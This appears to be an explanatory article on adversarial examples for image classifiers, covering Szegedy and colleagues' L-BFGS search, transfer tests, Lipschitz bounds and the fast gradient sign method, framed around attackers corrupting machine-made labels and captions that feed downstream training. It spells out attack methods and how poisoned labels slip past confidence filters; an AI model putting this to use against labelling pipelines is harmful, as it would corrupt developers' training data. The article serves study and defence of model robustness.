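# Adversarial Examples and the Threat They Pose to Machine-Labelled Data

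## Background: image classifiers, small changes and machine-made labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, although a person would still read the input correctly. For example, pixel changes too faint to see can turn a neural network's label for a photograph from "lion" into "library", a case cited in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

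The weakness matters more now that developers use models to label data. Labelling by hand is slow and costly, so developers have one model label or caption a large collection and train another model on the result. If an altered picture causes the labelling model to make a mistake, the wrong label can enter the training set and affect the second model, even though the attacker never touched it.

### From pixels to a label

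A digital image is a list of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a data set used in much of the early research, are grey-scale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture is a list of 784 numbers. Each number gives the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel. A network that accepts colour pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, a common size in early work on the photograph collection ImageNet, receives 154,587 numbers per picture.

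A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a label. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies every pixel value by a number called a weight and adds up the products to get a score for a class. A deep neural network chains many layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them. At the end stands one score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

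$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "cat", and researchers call that probability the model's confidence. The name is slightly misleading, because a model can be wrong in far more than 6% of the cases where its confidence is 0.94.

The loss measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and about 3.1 if it shows a dog. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

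With the weights held fixed, the same procedure can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. This gradient has one number per pixel, and the sign of each number shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. An attacker who has these numbers therefore knows which way to change every pixel. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack, changes the pixels this way in a single step.

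### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which later authors usually date to 2014. An attacker starts from an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly and adds a perturbation $r$, a list of small changes with one entry per pixel. The sum $x + r$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it but a person does not.

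Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. It pushes some pixels towards the wrong class and others away from it, and its contribution to any weighted sum is zero on average (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still labelled about half of a set of digits correctly after noise had made them hardly readable to people.

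Fooling images differ from adversarial examples in having no correct label. Nguyen and colleagues produced them mainly with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps a mutant whenever the network gives it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image received. On a network trained to read MNIST digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like handwriting but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On an ImageNet network, the median confidence across the classes was 88.11% for images built from regular patterns and 21.59% for images mutated pixel by pixel. Anyone who found a fooling image in a data set would see that it did not belong there, whereas an adversarial example looks like an ordinary picture.

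Classifiers also make many mistakes without an attacker. The ImageNet network in those experiments ranked a wrong label first on 42.6% of test images. These errors occur on unaltered photographs, whereas an adversarial example is found by searching for an image that the model gets wrong close to one that it gets right. A low error rate on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence about adversarial ones, because the test images weren't chosen by searching for the model's errors.

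### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Akhtar and Mian (2018) define the terms this way in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, and most work on images uses them the same way. Security researchers also call an attack "targeted" when it is aimed at particular inputs or users, so Biggio and Roli (2017), in their survey *Wild Patterns*, prefer "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the choice of label. The word has another meaning in research on training data. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, calls poisoning targeted when it aims to make the trained model misclassify one chosen example, and indiscriminate when it aims to lower the model's overall accuracy.

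A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can send the model queries and learn from its answers, or train a substitute model on similar data and build adversarial examples for the substitute. The second method relies on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to mislead another. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data contained pictures of animals, which is enough to start building a substitute.

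NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, which attacks a finished model in use, from poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training data to change what the model learns. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. A model that labels training data is itself a finished model in use, but its output is another model's training data. Altering a picture so that the labeller attaches the wrong label or caption, known as adversarial mislabelling, is therefore both evasion of the labeller and poisoning of the downstream model, which trains on the labeller's output. NIST also distinguishes poisoners who control the labels of their items from those who control only the items. With a machine labeller this difference is smaller, because whoever controls the picture also has some control over the label.

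### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. For a perturbation with entries $r_1, \dots, r_n$, three measures are common:

$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad \text{RMS}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{n}}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$$

The Euclidean length $\|r\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images as points in $n$-dimensional space. The root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel is that length divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The max norm $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and attacks that use it limit the change to each pixel to at most epsilon.

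Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square size of their changes, and one of their MNIST figures is 0.062. That is about 16 grey levels per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Euclidean length of the change is 0.062 × √784, or about 1.74. The same root-mean-square change to a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels would have a length of about 24.4, so Euclidean lengths from images of different sizes are not comparable.

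The max norm captures something that the other two miss, as two invented changes to an MNIST digit show:

| Change | Euclidean length | Root-mean-square change | Max norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.062 | 1.74 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Three pixels from black to white, the rest untouched | 1.73 | 0.062 | 1 |

None of the three metrics shows how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can score high on all of them without anyone noticing. Researchers use these metrics because a computer can calculate them. The claim that people still read the altered picture correctly needs separate evidence.

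An adversarial example also does not have to use the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli call the belief that it does the main misconception about attacks of this kind. Finding the smallest change is the right way to measure how sensitive a model is, but an attacker would rather set a limit on the size of the change and use all of it to raise the model's confidence in the wrong class.

### How machine-made labels come about

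Carlini cites an estimate that the labelled dataset ImageNet cost several million dollars to collect. Unlabelled images are cheap to gather, and he mentions elsewhere a classifier whose developers scraped a billion images from Instagram. A labelling pipeline takes advantage of this difference in cost. People label a small set of images by hand, and developers train a labeller on it. They then collect a much larger unlabelled set, often from the public web, and run the labeller on it. For each image $u$, the labeller returns probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat{y}$. A filter discards images for which the labeller's confidence is low. Developers add the remaining pairs $(u, \hat{y})$ to the hand-labelled set and train the downstream model on the combined set, with a loss that treats pseudo-labels the same as human labels.

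UDA, one of the methods that Carlini examined, sets the confidence cut-off at 0.95. An image that the labeller gives a 0.97 probability of being a dog is used in training as a dog, but it would be left out if the probability were 0.70. This filter would stop many minimal adversarial examples, because an image that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes gets similar probabilities for both. It does not protect against an attacker who has maximised the labeller's confidence.

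In the methods that Carlini studied, a single network predicts labels for the images and then trains on those labels. In other methods, a separate model that has already been trained supplies the labels. In both cases, people check little of the data. Carlini notes that human review of the unlabelled images would cancel the saving that made them attractive, and that anyone who can upload to the web can place images among them.

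Captioning is the form of machine labelling that has grown with image generators and with vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and produce text. *MONET* (2026), which presents a data set for training image generators, found that the captions that come with web images are often unreliable and in some cases unrelated to the picture, and used several vision-language models to write new ones. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) credits DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, with first showing that dense model-written captions sharply improve how well a generator follows its prompt. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, rewrote the captions once, and all the training recipes compared used that text, so an error by the captioner would have reached every one of them.

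Models often check captions too. *EditMGT* (2025), which describes an image-editing system, used GPT-4o to judge the accuracy of several captioning models, then chose one from the InternVL family to write three captions for each training image. Models also filter captions written by humans. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the 5.85 billion image-text pairs in LAION-5B passed through a filter built on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. An attack on such a filter would change which pairs enter the training set without changing the captions themselves.

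Language models can do the same job on text. NIST mentions sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by the attitude they express, as a predictive task for generative models. A developer can store the model's answers as labels and train a smaller classifier on them.

### Evasion before 2014

Spam filters failed in this way before deep image classifiers did. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Such a filter gives each word a weight, so spammers misspelled the incriminating words and added harmless ones. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. As late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier,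 but they had not designed the strategy for a nonlinear target.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) introduced a better attack in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, with a fixed limit on how much the input could change. For PDF files they allowed only additions, because removing content can corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier, and an attacker who had only a substitute model trained on 100 files did nearly as well as one who knew the real model. The basic attack worked less well against neural networks, because their scores hardly change far from the decision boundary and the gradient there gives no direction. Adding a term that pulled the files towards known harmless ones largely solved this problem.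 The paper also shows a handwritten "3" that a linear classifier takes for a "7", although Biggio and Roli's survey later described the digit results as attacks on nonlinear classifiers.

Biggio has an obvious stake in who came first, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also treats his group's finding as independent of the one by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio's group was trying to get past detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to know what deep networks learn. Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change that would alter a classification, and expected the objects in the pictures to change visibly. When people speak of the discovery of adversarial examples, they mean what this search found in deep image classifiers.

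## The first experiments: how Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples

Researchers expected a good classifier to ignore changes too small to alter what an image shows, such as brightening a photograph of a bus by one grey level. More exactly, they assumed that within a small radius of every training image, the network would keep giving the correct class a high probability. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption by searching for the smallest change to an image that would violate it.

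### The search for the nearest misread image

The group took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$. The first condition demands the chosen wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel between black and white. This is a targeted white-box attack.

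For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the answer. Such a classifier computes a score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and picks the class by its sign. The boundary between the classes is flat, so the shortest way to it runs along the weight vector $w$:

$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

An image with a score of 2, under weights of length 4, lies 2/4 = 0.5 from the boundary. This formula ignores the limits on pixel values. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) attacks deep networks by applying it repeatedly to a linear approximation of the network.

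The boundaries of a deep network are curved, and no such formula exists for them. The condition $f(x+r) = l$ is also awkward for an optimiser, because a label either changes or stays the same and gives no gradient to follow in between. The group therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first term grows with the size of the change. The second is the usual loss, computed as if $l$ were the correct label, so it falls as the network gives $l$ a higher probability. To lower the total, the group used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. It uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, so it can take better steps than it could by following the latest gradient alone, and it keeps every pixel within its allowed range. The weights stay fixed, so the search on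 an MNIST digit changes only its 784 pixel values.

When $c$ is large, the optimiser leaves the image as it is, but lowering $c$ too far makes it change the image more than it needs to. The closest adversarial example therefore comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the label $l$. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum $c$, but it should be the maximum, since $c$ multiplies the size of the change. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, repeated the search with the constant on the loss term instead and described the procedure in detail. They started from a tiny value and doubled it until the label changed. Then they repeatedly halved the interval between the largest value that had failed and the smallest that had worked, running the optimiser again at each step.

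This method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl. But a neural network's loss has many dips, and the optimiser can settle in one that is not the deepest. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the resulting error on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for a verification program to prove which perturbation is the smallest. With perturbations measured by the max norm, the program finished in 38 of 90 cases. A newer and stronger attack than the L-BFGS search came within about 12% of the true minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation the attack found.

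The L-BFGS search did somewhat worse than later attacks. On four networks for digits and small colour photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations were 4% to 30% larger than those of their own method, DeepFool. It also took more than 4 seconds on a digit that took DeepFool 0.11 seconds. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced part of the problem to the loss. Attacks using the usual logarithmic loss always succeeded in their MNIST tests, but the perturbations were a fifth to a third larger than those from the best loss they tried. They argue that, with the logarithmic loss, no fixed constant keeps the two terms in balance throughout the search.

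These errors all make the reported distances too long, because the search can miss the nearest adversarial example. The networks were therefore at least as sensitive as the published figures indicate. Small differences between networks are less reliable, because they may come from the search.

### A misread neighbour for every image

Six of the networks classified MNIST digits. Three were linear classifiers with softmax outputs, which differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. They are written 100-100-10 and 200-200-10, where the 10 is the number of output classes. The sixth was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For photographs, the group used AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and QuocNet, a network with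 about a billion parameters that other researchers had trained without labels on about 10 million images from YouTube. The group trained a car detector on QuocNet's top-layer features.

Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried on each of these networks. They show randomly chosen examples for AlexNet, which labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Across 64 such images, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. The car detector no longer recognised cars in altered pictures that look the same as the originals.

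The evidence that people would not notice the changes is the pictures themselves. It is strong for photographs but weaker for digits, where Tabacof and Valle found the distortions larger and more visible when they repeated the experiment. It is also unclear whether all the examples would survive being saved as image files. The search treats a pixel as any number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving an image rounds its pixel values. Carlini and Wagner note that most early work ignored this rounding, and that it matters when the changes are very small. The AlexNet changes measured 1.7 grey levels, so rounding could undo some of them unless the attacker repairs the images afterwards, as Carlini and Wagner did with theirs.

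On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the attacked networks to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, still left 51% of the digits correctly labelled. With a standard deviation of 0.1, noise caused no errors at all on the 100-100-10 and 200-200-10 networks. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size, and nobody would have discovered these inputs by testing a classifier on noisy pictures.

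Higher accuracy did not protect a network from adversarial examples. The linear classifier with the least weight decay misclassified 7.4% of ordinary test digits, and an average change of 0.062 was enough to make it misclassify every altered digit. The 100-100-10 network misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, but an average change of 0.058 had the same effect. Heavy weight decay raised the necessary change to 0.14, but the classifier trained with it misclassified a fifth of the ordinary test digits.

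### Do the examples work on other networks?

The group gave the examples made for each MNIST network to the other five to test whether the networks shared weak points. If each network had its own, an attacker would need the weights of the model that labels the data. In the table below, each row names the attacked network, followed by the average size of the change to the images, and each column names the tested network. The cells give the share of images that the tested network misclassified. The first two rows are a baseline.

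| Images | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 0.01 | Linear, decay 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered training images | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Made for linear, decay 0.0001 (0.062) | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for linear, decay 0.01 (0.1) | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
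| Made for linear, decay 1 (0.14) | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Made for 100-100-10 (0.058) | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Made for 200-200-10 (0.065) | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Made for autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

Szegedy and colleagues conclude that a relatively large fraction of the examples transfers to other models, which overstates the results in much of their table. Examples made for the 100-100-10 network fooled the linear classifier with the heaviest decay 21.1% of the time, but that classifier misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered images, so nothing had transferred. The high rates come mostly from the two rows with the largest changes. Where the change was below 0.09, the networks with hidden layers misclassified between 2% and 20.3% of the examples made for other models. That is still more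 than with noise of size 0.1, which caused almost no errors in these networks.

All six networks had trained on the same digits, which might explain the overlap. For a stricter test, the group split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a larger 123-456-10 network on the first half, and another 100-100-10 network on the second. This time they altered test images, which none of the three networks had trained on. Each cell below gives the error with the changes at their original size, about 0.06, and then with the same changes enlarged to 0.1.

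| Images | 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10 twin, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for 100-100-10, first half | 100%, then 100% | 26.2%, then 98% | 5.9%, then 43% |
| Made for 123-456-10, first half | 6.25%, then 96% | 100%, then 100% | 5.1%, then 22% |
| Made for the twin, second half | 8.2%, then 27% | 8.2%, then 50% | 100%, then 100% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 2.2%, then 2.6% | 2.6%, then 2.8% | 2.4%, then 2.7% |

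When the perturbations were not enlarged, transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data was modest. Examples made for the first 100-100-10 network caused 5.9% error on the network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for similar amounts of noise and 2.1% for unaltered test images. The transfer rates for perturbations at their original size all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 256, which suggests that the group tested samples of 256 images. If so, the 5.9% represents 15 images, compared with about six expected from noise.

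When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes, the twin's error rose to 43%. This is probably because a minimal adversarial example lies only just across the boundary of the network it was made for. Another network's boundary is slightly different, and a longer step in the same direction can cross both. Examples also transferred better between networks that shared training data. With changes of size 0.1, the transfer rates between the two networks trained on the first half of the data were 96% and 98%, while no rate between networks trained on different halves exceeded 50%.

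The paper describes the enlargement as 40% on average, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds. The figure may come from the reverse comparison, since 0.06 is 40% less than 0.1. The printed formula also contains an error. Taken literally, it gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.1, about one seventeenth the length of the original. The error rates make sense only if 0.1 is the root-mean-square size, as it is in the tables.

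An attacker who lacks the labeller's weights would care more about the enlarged examples. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that a machine cannot distinguish small perturbations from large ones, so the two are equivalent for security. The experiments provide less evidence about photographs, because the transfer tests used only non-convolutional networks that read digits. For AlexNet, the group had only first impressions that convolutional networks might behave similarly.

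### Bounding the effect layer by layer

The group also asked how much a small change at the input can grow on its way through a network. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of the last layer, a Lipschitz bound is a number $L$ such that

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+r)\| \le L\,\|r\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r$$

For a network with $K$ layers, one can bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds to get $L = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The last two steps never move two vectors further apart, so $L_k$ is at most the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound of this kind for a neural network. It remains a standard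 result in a recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

For AlexNet, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 793,000, not counting the normalisation layers, which have their own factors.

A small bound $L$ would rule out adversarial examples within a certain distance of the input. If the correct class's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $M$, the scores have to move by at least $M/\sqrt{2}$ to change the label, so no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change it. With a margin of 10 and a bound of 10, that distance is about 0.7. With the same margin and AlexNet's bound of 793,000, it is about 0.000009, far less than one grey level in a single pixel, so the guarantee is worthless. The bound also means little without the margin, because dividing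 all the scores by a thousand makes both $L$ and $M$ a thousand times smaller without changing any label.

A large bound, however, proves nothing, as the paper stresses. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the one the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that this rarely happens. In an idealised case with unrelated directions, the product for five layers is about 100 times too high. They also prove that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for two layers, which in practice rules out exact answers for large networks. This is one reason the product is still widely used, although *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as overly conservative.

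*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) tests how conservative it is to multiply the layers' separate Lipschitz bounds, using the convolutional layers of a trained AlexNet. The product was 2,510, while the strongest stretching the researchers found around any of 500 photographs was 1.44. Among a million random pairs of photographs, the ratio of output distance to input distance never exceeded 0.0073, so comparing two ordinary photographs reveals almost nothing about the worst direction near either of them. When the researchers moved 50 photographs along the direction of strongest stretching, changes of around 1% of the image's vector length were enough to alter AlexNet's label, in one case from "king snake" to "loggerhead turtle".

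The layer bounds therefore show that AlexNet's structure permits instability, possibly starting in the first layer, but they do not explain why a network trained on other data misclassifies the same picture.

### Rare but dense pockets

The 200-200-10 network misclassified only 1.54% of unseen digits, yet the search found a misclassified image close to every digit it started from. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form "pockets" of extremely low probability, which a test set would almost never contain. The pockets might also be dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to virtually every image. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, although there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

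The group's own bound shows that the comparison cannot be literally true. If $L$ is finite, every image that a network classifies with some margin has a neighbourhood, however tiny, that contains no adversarial examples. By the same argument, an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with some margin is surrounded by others. The conjecture has to mean that the pockets are small and close to most images. Those sizes and distances can be measured, and later measurements went against the conjecture.

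Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often such inputs occur without an attacker. Their noise experiments showed that random pixel changes rarely produce them, but two photographs of the same bus differ in light, angle and camera, not by independent noise in each pixel. The results therefore could not be used to estimate how many mislabelled images a labelling pipeline would collect by accident.

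The experiments also did not settle the cause. Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as blind spots of deep networks, and many readers attributed them to depth, although Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem. A linear classifier has no pockets, because flat boundaries divide its input space into one connected region per class. Yet an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool the least regularised linear classifier on MNIST, almost the same as for the networks with hidden layers.

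## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on the linear classifier, the case the pocket conjecture explains least well. They argued that a weighted sum over many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, and that deep networks behave similarly enough to have the same weakness. They also used this argument to derive an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient instead of the many required by the L-BFGS search.

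### How small changes add up

When an attacker adds a perturbation $r$ to a picture, the score $w \cdot x + b$ of a linear two-class classifier becomes

$$w \cdot (x + r) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot r$$

so it changes by $w \cdot r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, whatever the picture shows. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most epsilon. The term $w_i r_i$ can't exceed $\epsilon |w_i|$, and it reaches that value when $r_i$ has size epsilon and the same sign as $w_i$. The choice for one pixel doesn't restrict the choice for another, so all the terms can reach their maximum together:

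$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot r = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The perturbation that achieves this is $r = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, where the sign function replaces every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1. The paper omits $\epsilon$ from this formula, although the result includes that factor. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

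This perturbation has a max norm of epsilon whatever the size of the picture, but its effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, $n$. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm with image files in mind. Such files round pixel values to whole grey levels, so a sensible classifier should give the same class to two pictures that differ by less than one level in every pixel, but a linear classifier with enough inputs may give them different classes.

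An invented classifier takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with 150,528 input values between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one picture gets a score of 4. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, the two-class version of softmax, turns this score into a probability of 98%. With an epsilon of 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels, the best perturbation shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5.

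Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the shift is a sum of 150,528 independent terms of plus or minus 0.00007, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.027. This standard deviation is smaller than the aligned shift by a factor of √n, here about 388.

| Change to every pixel value | Shift in the score | New score | Probability of the correct class |
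|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.007 in random directions | typically 0.027 either way | about 4 | 98% |
| 0.0039 (one grey level) against the weights | −5.9 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 0.007 against the weights | −10.5 | −6.5 | 0.1% |

Random changes would need a size of about 1.03, more than the distance from black to white, to have a typical effect of 4. This agrees with the noise tests on MNIST.

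The shift in this example depends on how the weights are distributed as well as on the number of pixels. The weight vector has a Euclidean length of 3.88, spread evenly over the whole picture. If the classifier concentrated the same length evenly on 100 pixel values and ignored the rest, each of those weights would be 0.388, and an epsilon of 0.007 would shift the score by only 0.27. The shift also may not grow with $n$, because the mean weight may shrink as pictures get larger. With ten times as many pixels and weights a tenth of the size, $\epsilon m n$ would stay the same.

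### Replacing the loss with a straight line

A deep network has no single weight vector whose signs an attacker could copy. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss near the picture with its first-order approximation. If $J(x, y)$ is the loss on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, then

$$J(x + r,\, y) \approx J(x, y) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

The first term does not depend on $r$, so the attacker only has to make $g \cdot r$ as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than epsilon. This is the linear problem again, with $g$ in place of $w$, and it has the same solution:

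$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack starts with a forward pass, which gives the loss on the original picture. A backward pass then gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies it by epsilon and adds the result to the picture. Finally, the attacker resets any pixel value outside the range from black to white to the nearest allowed value.

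Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only a single backward pass, but nothing guarantees that the network will misclassify the result. FGSM applies a change of fixed size in one step, whereas the L-BFGS search looks for the smallest change that works.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the max norm limits the change to each pixel separately. Suppose a picture has three pixels, the gradient entries are 0.5, −0.02 and 0.001, and epsilon is 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.0521. The third pixel contributes only 0.0001 of this, but leaving it unchanged would not allow larger changes to the other two. Under a limit on Euclidean length, it would, so the optimal step puts nearly all of the change into the first pixel. That step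 is $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient, a variant that Akhtar and Mian credit to Miyato and colleagues.

For logistic regression, the linear two-class model with probability $\sigma(s)$, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Let $y$ be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The loss and its gradient are

$$J = \log\big(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)}\big), \qquad \nabla_x J = -y\,\sigma\big(-y\,s(x)\big)\,w$$

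The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is always positive, so the gradient has the signs of $-y\,w$ for every picture. A step along those signs lowers $y\,s(x)$ by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, the most any permitted perturbation can achieve. The loss rises whenever $y\,s(x)$ falls, so this step also raises the loss as much as possible. The straight-line estimate of the loss can still be badly wrong. In the invented example, it predicts a loss of 0.21 after the attack, while the true loss is 6.5. The attack succeeds anyway because it uses only the gradient's signs.

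Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the fast gradient sign method on a model that distinguishes threes from sevens. At an epsilon of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation shows the signs of the model's weights, and a person would not recognise either digit in it.

With more than two classes, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation within epsilon, even for a linear model. The gradient mixes the weight vectors of all the classes in proportions that depend on the picture, so its signs can change as the picture changes. In a deep network, the weights that affect the output can also change from one picture to the next. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original picture, and uses it over the whole distance epsilon.

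### The panda that became a gibbon

The paper's best-known figure shows FGSM applied to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. GoogLeNet labels the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labels the sign pattern alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When 0.007 times this pattern is added to the photograph, the result still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

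The attack raised the loss for "panda" without targeting another class, and "gibbon" ended up with the highest score. The network was far from certain about the original photograph, which made the label easier to change. Even so, the two probabilities imply that the difference between the scores for "panda" and "gibbon" changed by more than 5. A labelling pipeline with a confidence cut-off of 0.95 would discard the original photograph and keep the altered one with its wrong label.

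According to the paper, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to its own scale. That step would be 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's scale must be wider. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, the step would be 0.0078.

### Are deep networks linear enough?

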